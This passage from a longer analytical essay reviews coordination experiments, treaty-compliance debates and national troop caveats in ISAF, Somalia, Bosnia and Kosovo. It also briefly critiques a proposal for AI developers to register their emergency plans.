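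Choosing 7 is thus worthwhile in groups of up to seven. In a group of 15, it is worthwhile only if each of the other players is at least about 95 per cent reliable. The groups differ only in how many people must choose 7 at once, not in how selfish or careless the players are.

The limit of seven depends heavily on the assumptions. If care costs only 0.02 a step, *p* needs to be only one tenth, and the same 90 per cent reliability supports a group of 22. The calculation also assumes that members act independently. If they tend to hold firm or give way together, perhaps because they all watch the same ally, they are more likely to all choose 7 than the multiplication implies.

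Experimenters also disagree about how general the collapse is. Most have found that coordination gets harder as groups grow or effort becomes more expensive, but players who did real work instead of picking numbers put in more effort. The collapse also depends on tying payoffs to the group's lowest choice. In a companion experiment with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median choice instead, and groups settled near their first-round result, so a good start lasted. Early goodwill may therefore be enough to sustain a joint body whose results depend on its typical member, but probably not one whose results depend on its worst member.

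### When nobody knows where the danger lies

In some joint tasks, the members' efforts add up, so others can make up for the least willing member. These tasks succeed if the total is enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested such a case with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and 10 expensive ones, costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

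In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both, with all values equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average group target | Average group contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
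| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | None avoided it |
| Both | 167 | 80 | None avoided it |

Chance had almost no effect on the results in the last two rows. Of those 20 groups, 16 contributed too little to avoid the loss at any possible threshold, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent risk of it.

When the threshold is known and everyone else has contributed 15 chips, a student who gives nothing saves the €6 that his own 15 chips would cost, but loses €15 as a result. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each player, and the chip pays each player another 5 cents. The ten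 players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but its contributor gains only 20 cents, so a selfish player would not contribute it even if he trusted the others completely.

More than a third of the students in each uncertain-threshold version contributed exactly 10 chips, the number they could buy cheaply, although the prediction for selfish players was that they would give nothing. Members of a joint body may likewise take inexpensive precautions against a vague danger but not expensive ones.

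In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail above it. Their experiment strongly supported this. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did worst when they didn't even know the odds, and that early signals of willingness to contribute helped.

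*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to AI developers. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. The work is a position paper with no new experiment, and it overstates the earlier results. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but all ten groups with uncertain consequences avoided the loss. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to doubt about how others will respond. That doubt would make things worse, but the expensive chip is a bad purchase even without it.

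A registry of plans could therefore help developers that want to act together but are unsure of one another. It would help less where each developer would rather leave the burden to the others, although the proposed bonds, which a company would forfeit if it failed to act as filed, could help in that case. Agreeing on a capability threshold wouldn't restore the version of the game in which coordination is easy either, because crossing the threshold doesn't automatically cause a loss.

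### From students to governments

The students in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. They were anonymous equals who knew the exact payoffs and answered to nobody. A defence minister answers to a parliament, works with allies of very different sizes and has only a rough idea of what success is worth. Governments and companies also have options that the laboratory ruled out, such as inspecting one another, paying a reluctant member or leaving.

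Some of these differences make real coordination easier and others make it harder, so the percentages don't carry over to real alliances. The 72 per cent, for example, is not an estimate of the failure rate in an alliance of 15. Outside the laboratory, even the direction of an effect is only a reasonable guess, though a better one where the arithmetic also predicts it.

Using professionals as subjects might help somewhat, but it wouldn't solve the bigger problem of deciding which game a real joint body is playing. NATO's mission in Afghanistan had elements of several games. Holding a province against a local uprising depended on the total number of troops, while keeping a planned operation secret was closer to the minimum game, since a single leak could expose it.

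### Easy promises

Evidence from real agreements seems more encouraging at first. By the 1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties, with very little enforcement. They argued that failures usually come from vague texts, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that the remedies are clearer procedures, technical help and more openness. The neglect of Ghormach fits this view quite well.

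Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding that compliance with treaties is high but object to the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that an orchestra with little practice chooses easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty requires little.

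Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start from tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again. A 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact limit depends on the curves they chose, but the reason for it is more general. As an agreement gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement.

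The same problem affects any count of how often members of a joint body obey. A contingent with enough caveats can carry out every order it receives, and a developer can fully comply with a promise to do what it was already doing.

The usual reply is that shallow agreements can deepen as members learn to trust one another on easy tasks, build procedures and then take on harder ones. Foch's mandate grew step by step in the spring of 1918, though a German offensive was a major reason. Laboratory games also offer some support, since players cooperated more when they chose small initial stakes themselves than when an experimenter imposed the same stakes. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is probably the best real case. It began in 1987 with partial cuts, which governments later turned into a phase-out. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and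 Barrett and Dannenberg credit those restrictions with enforcing it. It therefore shows that a modest treaty can deepen, but gives no reason to think that this happens without penalties.

Deeper agreements also attract fewer members. Suppose ten countries would each accept a cut of 10 units, but only three would accept 40. If the result depends on the total cut, the three achieve more, with 120 units against 100. If it depends on the least careful country, a deep agreement among three achieves almost nothing, because the other seven carry on as before. This is a reason to prefer broad membership in export control and deep commitments in something like raising troops. The reason isn't conclusive, because a small, strict group can sometimes make outsiders want to join.

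### Caveats, promises, group size and penalties

In the minimum game, a declared caveat is a member's announcement that it will never choose above, say, 3. If the others believe that everyone will now choose 3, they each earn $0.90. If they don't know about the limit and choose 7, they earn $0.50, and after a few such rounds they will probably lower their choices towards 1. So declaring a limit saves the others wasted effort, even though it doesn't raise the minimum. A real commander who knows about the limit can do better by giving the task to someone else. Partial declarations are common. War on the Rocks noted that governments passed their caveats to NATO commanders both formally and informally, and an informal hint may never reach a commander's successor.

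Players' promises are more reliable in some of these games than in others. When the threshold was certain, 98 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's students contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged. The pledges weren't binding in either case, but students had good reason to keep them when the threshold was certain. In the minimum game, a player who means to choose 1 gains nothing by claiming he will choose 7, because he earns $0.70 regardless. But a company that intends to carry on does gain if its competitors believe its promise to stop and stop themselves. This is a problem for any plan for AI developers to pause together, and it is probably part of the appeal of a competitor clause.

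Small groups with fixed membership did best in the laboratory. A joint body can imitate this by dividing a large task among groups of two or three that work together for a long time. For instance, each reserve unit could have one outpost to rescue. Frequent troop rotation would presumably undo some of the benefit.

Even small penalties can matter in the minimum game. A fine of $0.05 for each step below 7 halves the effective cost of effort, so *p* need only be one quarter, and at 90 per cent reliability the largest workable group grows from seven to 14. The game with an uncertain threshold is harder to fix, because the fine would have to exceed €0.80 for each expensive chip a player withholds.

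Joint bodies, however, can seldom collect a fine. Members could instead retaliate by reducing their own efforts, but that also hurts everyone who kept the agreement. In the minimum game, it hurts them without making the offender any worse off. Trade restrictions avoid this problem because they take away something outside the shared task, and they can fall mainly on the country that stays out. An industry association might use expulsion in the same way if its companies valued membership enough, though the chemical industry's safety programme began without formal sanctions.

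## Comparisons of the limits countries set on their troops

The delegation model predicts that officers will refuse a joint task when the penalty at home is high enough, but it doesn't explain why some governments threaten penalties and others don't. ISAF is a good case for studying this question because more than a dozen democracies sent sizeable contingents under one mandate and set very different limits on them. Saideman and Auerswald compared these limits for 2003 to 2009, using about 85 interviews with senior officers and officials. More than 30 interviewees were Canadian, 15 were German and 10 were French, and the study examined those three countries in detail.

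Governments often classify their rules of engagement, and most interviewees spoke anonymously, so the two researchers seldom list a country's exact caveats. Instead, they grade each country as tight, medium or loose, mainly by whether its troops could serve in the dangerous south and east and whether they could join offensive operations. They left out special forces because they lacked unclassified information about them. They call this a significant omission, since a leader may send special forces to avoid the restrictions on regular troops.

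### What the limits covered

The examples below come from the article and from the 2009 conference paper that preceded it, also titled *NATO at War*.

| Limit on | Example from Afghanistan |
|---|---|
| Place | German troops stayed in the north unless the defence minister allowed a temporary move |
| Task | Germany opted out of offensive operations |
| Opening fire | German troops could use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or imminent |
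| Time of day | At least one contingent did not operate at night |
| Partners | At least one country's troops could not join missions alongside a historical rival |
| Passengers | At least one ally apparently would not carry Afghans in its helicopters, even injured ones |
| Permission | French trainers had to call Paris before following their Afghan unit out of its area |

Several limits on the same troops can add up. Germany kept its soldiers out of the south, where ISAF most needed troops for offensive operations, and its rule on opening fire barred them from shooting at attackers who had begun to withdraw or change position. Because of that rule, they might have added little in the south even if Germany had let them go there.

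NATO commanders have kept spreadsheets of declared caveats since at least the Bosnian mission. A requirement to get permission from the home government is hard to record in a spreadsheet, because its effect depends on who answers and how quickly. Andrew Leslie, the senior Canadian officer in Afghanistan in 2003, found that the Canadian government almost always approved his requests, often immediately. But according to several Canadian officers, when the allies responded to a large prison break in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan unit arrived about 24 hours late because the French government had to give permission.

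Unwritten limits are even harder to study. Violence in the Kosovo town of Mitrovica in 2008 may have exposed some that NATO's commanders there had not known about. An observer could also easily mistake limits that units impose on themselves for caution or a lack of equipment. The word "caveat" causes difficulty too. German officers told the researchers that Germany had no caveats, then described several restrictions.

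A written caveat may also fail to restrain anyone. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel who served in Kabul in 2003 and 2004, had to collect heavy weapons in the Panjshir Valley, but Belgian rules confined his troops to ISAF headquarters and the airport. The defence minister refused him an exception. According to the book chapter *NATO at War*, Housen took Belgian troops anyway, largely because Brussels could not find out unless somebody died. In the delegation model's terms, the penalty at home was real, but *p*, the chance of suffering it, was close to zero.

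Fermann and Frost-Nielsen (2018), in *Conceptualizing caveats for political research*, argue that scholars have used the word "caveat" so inconsistently that their findings are hard to compare. They propose measuring direct reservations on the use of force by comparing them with the coalition's rules of engagement, and indirect ones by the tasks a contingent accepts and the places it may go. Germany's rule on lethal force would count as direct, and the confinement of its troops to the north as indirect. This would make comparisons more consistent, but researchers would still need access to the rules, and both measures would probably miss a unit that quietly holds back.

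### Coalitions and single leaders

Saideman and Auerswald's explanation of these limits starts with who decides on them. Suppose three parties govern together and only the largest is keen to send troops. One partner will agree only if the troops stay in a quiet province, and the other only if they avoid offensive operations. The largest party accepts both conditions, because otherwise no troops go or the government falls. Lifting either condition later requires the consent of the party that demanded it, so the conditions tend to last.

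A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, doesn't have to bargain with coalition partners over limits on troops and can set many or none. Saideman and Auerswald argue that the choice then depends on the leader's priorities, which usually formed earlier in their career. Leaders who care most about the result of a mission set few limits, while those who care most about how their troops behave set more.

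The article grades the 16 countries that had at least 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009.

| Government | Tight | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | None | Denmark |
| President, single party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

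By the end of the period, one of the eight coalition countries had loose limits, compared with five of the other eight. If the type of government made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 17. That is suggestive, but it depends on how the researchers sorted the countries. Turkey had a coalition only until 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, and moving it to the non-coalition group raises the figure to about one in eight. Australia had a coalition until 2007, and also moving it to the coalition group brings the figure back to one in 17. The grades are also matters of judgement. Romania is graded tight in the article and medium in the book chapter, and France is graded loose even though its officers still had to call Paris.

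The explanation is also easier to disprove in the upper row than in the lower one, where it allows any grade until someone has studied the leader. Denmark is the clear exception in the upper row, probably because a coalition attaches conditions only when some party in it wants them, and Danish parties have often agreed about using force. When Denmark sent fighter jets to Libya in 2011, every party in parliament and 78 per cent of the public approved, according to *Good News* (Jakobsen and Møller, 2012).

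In 2004, NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former Dutch legislator, blamed caveats largely on parliaments that must approve deployments. Mello (2019), in *National restrictions in multinational military operations*, cites a survey of 49 democracies that found 21 whose parliaments could veto a deployment in advance, though four of those countries later curbed parliament's role. Denmark's parliament has such a veto, yet Danish troops had loose limits. Mello argues that a parliamentary veto matters only when enough legislators object to the mission. A constitutional rule can apply regardless of what legislators want. Finland and Ireland, for example, require a UN mandate before they send troops.

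### Canada, Germany and France

Canada's limits changed the most. In 2002 its commanders needed advance approval for any mission that might cause collateral damage, which in practice meant calling home whenever the battle group left its base. In early 2004 the Canadian brigadier leading NATO's effort in Kabul had to ask Ottawa before exposing Canadians to "a higher degree of risk". Replies could take a day or more, and a few times he had to look for another country's troops while he waited. Rick Hillier, the Canadian general who commanded all of ISAF that year, called his Canadian battalion the CAN'T BAT, a play on NATO's abbreviation CANBAT. He could not overrule the colonel in charge of Canada's own contingent without calling Ottawa.

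Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces in 2005. David Fraser led the Canadians through the heavy fighting of summer 2006 under written orders that gave him "full freedom to authorize and conduct operations as you see fit". Headquarters asked him to report planned operations in advance when he could, but he did not have to wait for approval. Fraser's successor, Tim Grant, sent troops out of Kandahar to help the British in Helmand and never had to turn down a NATO request because of a Canadian limit.

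Saideman and Auerswald's argument might predict bargaining and more conditions under a minority government, which Canada had from 2004, but they say the opposition parties disagreed too much to impose any together, and prime ministers left the details to the head of the armed forces. Hillier's predecessor, Ray Henault, agreed in a later interview that the 1993 scandal in which Canadian soldiers in Somalia beat a detainee to death had influenced his decisions. Hillier and his staff had found tight limits enormously frustrating when they served in the Balkans and elsewhere.

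There is strong evidence that Canada's top officer set the limits, because they changed when the top officer changed, and the researchers obtained orders from before and after. The evidence for why they changed is weaker. Somalia also shaped Hillier's views, but he learned more from Canada's reaction to the scandal than from the scandal itself. If the same event can make an officer either more or less cautious, its influence is hard to test with only two officers. The mission was also changing, and *NATO at War* notes that the new freedom coincided with Canada's move to Kandahar and to heavier fighting, where any commander might have found it impractical to call Ottawa so often.

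Germany's lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, must approve each deployment and renew it every year. Its mandates for Afghanistan capped the number of troops and confined most of them to the north, but did not mention night or offensive operations. German officials gave Saideman and Auerswald several reasons for the additional limits on these operations, including the minister's weak political position and the chancellor's wish to keep Afghanistan off the front pages. The researchers thought the governing coalition was mostly guessing what legislators would tolerate.

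An episode in 2009 supports them. As fighting increased around Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, lifted some restrictions on offensive operations and heavy weapons at a general's request. Members of the parliamentary defence committee were surprised to learn of it in July. Jung's apparent secrecy suggests he feared their reaction. But the episode shows that at least some of a coalition's limits can change quickly if one minister can change them quietly. The researchers think the looser rules probably lapsed in practice after a controversial air strike that September.

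France fits the claim that a president decides alone. Jacques Chirac kept the regular troops in Kabul, where there was little fighting, while a small group of special forces fought near the Pakistani border from 2003 to 2007 with almost no publicity. Nicolas Sarkozy became president in May 2007, and within about a year French trainers were working in the south and a battalion had gone to Kapisa, a more dangerous area near the capital. Sarkozy had gained no new legal powers over such deployments.

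The French case gives weaker support to the claim about past experience. The researchers themselves say that Chirac limited France's commitment because he had fallen out with the Bush administration and wanted a larger European role in defence. Sarkozy wanted France back in NATO's command structure and thought its influence there depended on doing more in Afghanistan. A president with quite a different career could have made the same calculations about allies.

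### Threat, public opinion and culture

Saideman and Auerswald test three other explanations for caveats. One is threat, which should have led countries attacked by terrorists linked to Afghanistan or Pakistan to give their troops more freedom. But Spain kept tight limits after the Madrid bombings of 2004 killed 191 people, while Poland set loose ones although it had suffered no such attack. Britain did not change how its troops operated after the London bombings of 2005.

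Public opinion doesn't seem to explain the differences either. Average support for the mission between 2006 and 2008 was 21 per cent in Poland and 18 per cent in Turkey, but Polish troops had few restrictions and Turkish troops had many. British support was slightly lower than German support. Canada and France loosened their limits even though the mission wasn't gaining popularity in either country.

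However, the researchers' figures suggest that public opinion could matter more than they conclude. Of the 14 countries with comparable polls, seven had support below 40 per cent, and four of those had tight caveats. None of the seven with higher support did. Data from the missing countries, Belgium and Romania, could weaken this pattern, and the 40 per cent cut-off was chosen after looking at the data. Still, popular missions may not need tight limits, while the limits on unpopular ones depend on institutions and leaders. Saideman and Auerswald come close to this view when they write that caveats varied widely only among countries with less support.

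Strategic culture, a country's settled ideas about the proper use of force, changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why Canada and France changed course in a year or two. In Germany, culture and institutions are hard to separate because the memory of the Second World War made many Germans wary of using force and also shaped the constitution that gives parliament its power over deployments. There are at least four explanations, and 16 countries are too few to determine how much each contributed.

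### Libya and the United Nations

In *NATO in Afghanistan*, the book that grew out of this research, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) draw on more than 250 interviews and add two countries outside NATO, Australia and New Zealand. They also examine NATO's air campaign in Libya and conclude that the same domestic politics operated there. That campaign lasted from 19 March to 31 October 2011 with no coalition casualties, according to RAND, an American research institute, so governments had much less to fear from it at home than from the war in Afghanistan.

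Countries still limited their forces in the 2011 Libya campaign. Danish and Norwegian aircraft bombed ground targets, while the Dutch government restricted its F-16s to patrolling the no-fly zone and enforcing the arms embargo. British pilots aborted a bombing mission because civilians were in the area, in effect using the "red card", a country's right to refuse a mission. Britain doesn't fit the theory that coalition governments restrict their forces more, because a coalition had governed it since 2010 and it was still one of the most active bombers.

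Frost-Nielsen compared the Danish, Dutch and Norwegian contributions in a 2017 article that Mello summarises. He tested three explanations (bargaining at home, concern for the alliance and leaders' fear of risk) and found that each could account for at least one country. He concluded that domestic politics determines whether a government sets caveats, while outside pressure determines which kind. This seems plausible, because a minister whose partners in government insist on some limit will presumably look for the one that annoys the allies least.

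There is much less research on UN missions. *The politics of multinational military operations* (Mello and Saideman, 2019) lists them, along with EU and African Union operations, among the subjects that scholars still have to examine. The Canadian officers around Hillier recalled that in the UN mission in Croatia, Canadian soldiers had to deliberately put themselves in danger before they could use their weapons. Canadians also served at Srebrenica before the Dutch. According to the officers, the Canadians left because they saw what was coming and knew that Canadian and UN rules would prevent them from responding. UN contingents would probably be harder to compare than ISAF's, because the UN forbids its troops to act on instructions from home, which gives a government with limits an extra reason not to declare them.

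### Whether caveats are worth having

The main argument for caveats is that they let reluctant states join. *NATO at War* explains that the alliance decides by consensus, and if every member had to take part in every operation, hesitant members would vote against most. The 1999 Kosovo campaign, for example, lacked UN authorisation, which made it legally awkward for several governments. Germany sent Tornados armed against Serbian air defences, and Norway ruled out ground attacks by its F-16s. According to Mello, these limits enabled both countries to take part.

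Nobody can know what Germany or Norway would have done without the limits, and a government that wants an easier assignment has an incentive to exaggerate how little its parliament will accept. Jung's secrecy is some evidence that a government's fear of its parliament can be genuine. Canada's experience also suggests that political pressure can restrict the length of a mission instead of what its troops may do. The opposition parties never agreed on limits for the troops in Kandahar, but parliament extended the mission only for short periods, and the combat mandate ended in 2011.

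Critics argue that caveats cripple the force. John Craddock, then NATO's supreme commander, said that they "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan". As a rough measure of the scale, the six countries with tight caveats, by the article's grading, supplied about 11,700 of the 80,750 troops in the 16 contingents, or one in seven. Excluding American troops, their share was one in three. These figures date from around the end of 2009, after a large American build-up, so the problem had been worse earlier.

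Troops with tight caveats are still useful, because even if they do only part of the work, they can free others for the rest. The French move to Kapisa, for example, let some American units go south. If Germany had stayed at home, another country would have had to garrison the north, or it would have been left empty. The fair comparison is usually between a restricted contingent and no contingent, because the country was not offering an unrestricted one.

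Caveats may leave some contingents unable to do much useful work. In Iraq after 2003, Japanese troops could not secure their own perimeter and relied on the Dutch, and a Thai battalion's rules did not let it leave its camp. Canadian officers disagreed about what a heavily restricted contingent could contribute in southern Afghanistan. Hillier thought it would have no effect and might end in disaster for the contingent, while others thought it could at least guard bases. Caveats seem worth accepting when the commander knows about them in advance and has useful work that fits within them.

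The claim that caveats helped to lose ground in Afghanistan remains untested. Saideman and Auerswald write that caveats, together with troop shortages, gave the insurgents breathing room and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. Their interviews can show that commanders believed this, but their comparison explains where caveats come from and doesn't measure their effect on the war. Comparing violence between provinces wouldn't settle the question, because the most restricted contingents tended to serve in the quieter provinces, and a naive comparison would make caveats appear to reduce violence.

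### Attempts to reduce them

De Hoop Scheffer described his work on the problem in 2004 as "a permanent fight against national caveats". A year later the NATO Parliamentary Assembly called for fewer caveats and, above all, an end to undeclared ones. According to Mello's summary of the Assembly's 2006 report, governments had by then lifted some major caveats, but several governments still barred their troops from combat.

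The allies' promise at Riga in November 2006 covered all of Afghanistan, but only *in extremis* (in an emergency). Three years later, the conference version of *NATO at War* reported that the term was still unclear and that commanders could not base plans on it.

Dozens of caveats remained after the summit. The usual estimate of 50 to 80 known caveats combines remarks by one NATO general in October 2006 and another in June 2008. The number is also a poor measure of progress, since one caveat might confine 4,000 soldiers to a region while another might only affect who can board a helicopter.

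The three countries that Saideman and Auerswald studied most closely loosened their limits for other immediate reasons. Canada did so under a new head of the armed forces, more than a year before the Riga summit. Germany did so when the fighting reached its sector. France did so under a new president, Sarkozy, although he did want more influence in NATO. Several of the researchers' interviewees said that countries with fewer restrictions had more say among the allies in Afghanistan.

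## Inquiries and audits of failed peace operations

A commander's recollection of Afghanistan years later can't establish how a caveat affected a particular incident. Official inquiries get closer because investigators can read cables and duty logs and question the people who wrote them. Investigators can often work out who asked for what, when the request arrived and who turned it down. But inquiries don't show how often joint forces fail, because they examine failures, and successful missions may have involved just as many calls to capitals.

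### Somalia, 1993

UNOSOM II, the UN force that took over in Somalia in May 1993, had an unusually broad mandate. United Nations Peacekeeping lists military tasks that covered the whole country, including acting against any faction that broke the ceasefire, keeping control of the factions' heavy weapons and seizing small arms from unauthorised groups.

The United States kept some of the strongest troops available for this work, a quick reaction force of 1,167 soldiers, under its own operational control instead of the UN commander's. According to Wikipedia's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*, the force needed approval from US Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the region, to respond to a UN emergency.

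On 3 October 1993, American special forces under a separate American command raided a house in Mogadishu to seize aides of the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Militiamen shot down two helicopters and trapped the soldiers near the wrecks. A rescue needed armoured vehicles, which the Americans lacked but the Malaysian and Pakistani contingents had. The rescue column did not reach the trapped men until the early hours of 4 October.

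In *Resolution 885 (1993)*, the UN Security Council provided for a commission of inquiry into the attacks on the force. The commission's findings appeared in June 1994 with the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994). The commission concluded that the force commander did not effectively control several contingents, which kept seeking orders from home before carrying out his orders, and that major operations in support of the UN mandate took place entirely outside UN command. The best-known dispute within the force involved Italy, whose general preferred negotiating with Aidid's militia to fighting it. The UN asked Italy to replace him, and Italy refused.

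Italy did less than the UN commander wanted, while the United States did more than he had ordered and then needed other contingents to rescue its soldiers. A single command would probably have had armour ready before the raid, but it would still have had too few troops to carry out its mandate to disarm unwilling factions. *Operation RESTORE HOPE in Somalia*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, blames both an overambitious UN mandate and very poor command and control. This is a service journal's opinion, but the two explanations fit together, since governments that doubt a mandate have more reason to tell their officers to check with them before following UN orders.

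The United States withdrew its troops by the end of March 1994, and the Security Council dropped forcible disarmament from the mandate. The main lasting change in American policy was PDD-25, which set written conditions for serving under UN commanders. The members thus responded to a failure of divided command mostly by limiting what they would do together.

### The dual key in Bosnia

In Bosnia, authority was divided between two joint bodies, and between each body and its members. The UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR) had lightly armed soldiers on the ground, and NATO had the aircraft. The fullest official account of how they worked together is the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), which Secretary-General Kofi Annan based on interviews and classified UN files. Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department for much of the war, so he was judging some of his own decisions. He acknowledges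 this and criticizes the UN harshly, but he could not compel governments to open their files.

On 9 August 1993, NATO's council approved a dual key for air strikes. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. NATO could then strike only if both UNPROFOR's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe agreed. UN officials distinguished close air support, which protected UN soldiers under attack, from air strikes, which could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose.

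NATO hoped to use the aircraft to make the Bosnian Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried that the Serbs would take revenge on UN soldiers. A dual key favours the more reluctant holder, which here was usually the UN. Even so, the arrangement worked at first. Serb forces pulled back from key positions on two mountains near Sarajevo within days of its approval, and UNPROFOR's staff in Bosnia thought the threat of air strikes was part of the reason. Annan also credits air power with some effect at Sarajevo and Goražde in early 1994. But after air strikes near Sarajevo in May 1995, the Serbs took hundreds of UN personnel hostage, and the UN became far more reluctant to use air power.

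Air power mattered so much because UNPROFOR had few soldiers. The Security Council had told it to deter attacks on six "safe areas", including Srebrenica. The force commander estimated he needed about 34,000 more troops. The Council approved a "light option" of 7,600 and relied on the threat of air action to make up the difference. None of the five governments that sponsored the safe-area resolution initially offered any of the additional troops.

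### Six days at Srebrenica

By July 1995, the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had about 150 fighting men. Bosnian Serb forces had blocked its fuel and spare parts and had stopped roughly 150 of its soldiers from returning from leave. When the Serbs attacked on 6 July, they had about 2,000 troops with tanks and artillery. A Dutch request for air support had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before it reached NATO.

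| Date in July 1995 | What the Dutch battalion asked for | What happened to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon | Close air support after tank fire hit an observation post | Tuzla approved it, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it |
| 8 July, early afternoon | Close air support for the same post | Sarajevo again discouraged it and preferred to withdraw the crew |
| 10 July, evening | Close air support against infantry above the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it, but the force commander in Zagreb decided to wait until morning |
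| 11 July, from 07:45 | Close air support, probably in two separate requests | A request reached Zagreb at about 11:00, and the UN's civilian chief approved it at 12:17 |

NATO aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40 on 11 July. By then, a Serb flag had been flying over a bakery in the town for half an hour. The Dutch had fired warning shots and flares but never shot directly at the attackers.

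Part of the delay that morning came from confusion. From about 07:00 the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers, expecting large air strikes that they believed headquarters had already arranged, while their superiors waited for them to report that the attack had resumed. Accounts differ on what then delayed the paperwork. A staff officer in Tuzla may have thought the request was incomplete or on the wrong form, or the fax line may have been down. Meanwhile, NATO's aircraft, in the air since 06:00, had to return to Italy for fuel.

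At a 2015 conference in The Hague, former participants agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). The chronology suggests that it did so indirectly. In Annan's account of the six days, no NATO commander turned down a request, and the first two requests apparently never reached anyone who held a key. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged them because he understood the force commander's criteria for using air power to be very restrictive. Staff officers who expect a refusal may stop a request themselves, much as a commander may avoid giving orders that a contingent would reject.

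The early refusals may have done the most harm. Documents from Serb sources suggest that the attack had limited aims at first. Serb officials later said they decided to advance to the town once they judged that UNPROFOR would not or could not stop them.

Annan reports no instructions from The Hague before the town fell, although Dutch officers held several of the posts that handled the requests, including chief of staff in both Sarajevo and Zagreb. On the evening of 10 July the force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, had his chief of staff ask which response the Dutch defence minister supported. The answer appears to have been that the Netherlands would accept whatever Janvier decided, even if the Serbs retaliated against Dutch hostages. Janvier told his staff that night that he had held the aircraft back because it was dark and the Dutch infantry on the ground were better placed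 to stop the Serb infantry.

The Dutch government did intervene the next day, after the bombs had fallen. When the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and to shell the town and the refugees, the defence minister telephoned to ask for an end to the air action. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's civilian chief in the region, felt he had to agree. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. Nobody can know whether more bombing would have prevented this. Annan thought stronger Dutch resistance might have slowed the Serbs, but might also have provoked them into shelling the crowded compound.

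The Dutch may also have been counting on air support that their allies had already decided to withhold. DutchNews (2015) reported a claim by the Dutch investigative programme Argos that the United States, France and Britain had decided in May 1995 to cancel air strikes without telling the Netherlands. Annan had found nothing to support a related suspicion, that someone gave up air power in exchange for the hostages, but that is a different claim, and a decision among three governments might have left no trace in UN files.

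Annan writes that he and his colleagues were reluctant to use air power because they thought it would bring the UN into the war, might get out of their control, would disrupt aid deliveries, and would lead the Serbs to take revenge on UN troops. None of these reasons was a national caveat. Troop-contributing governments shared the fear of reprisals, but UN officials would have had it even if the soldiers had belonged to the UN. Weak forces and an unclear purpose seem to explain more of the failure than the divided command, which mainly caused delays when the battalion had no time to spare.

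### Kosovo and Juba

NATO's Kosovo Force had more than 17,000 troops and a UN mandate to keep the province secure when riots began on 17 March 2004. Over two days, mostly ethnic Albanian rioters attacked Serbs and other minorities across the province. Nineteen people died, about 4,000 fled, and rioters burned hundreds of houses and around 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries.

The contingents responded under different national rules, and some used force to hold back crowds. In Prizren, German soldiers failed to stop rioters from burning Serb houses and churches. German law at the time barred them from using tear gas, so they had few options between standing aside and shooting. Germany later changed that law, and other governments relaxed some of their limits.

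National rules look more directly responsible here than at Srebrenica, because the force was large and had a clear task. But NATO has not published a detailed inquiry, so outsiders cannot check which orders the commander gave or who refused them. Riots broke out in many places at once, and most of the soldiers lacked the training and equipment for crowd control, so a force under a single command might also have failed to protect many of the same churches.

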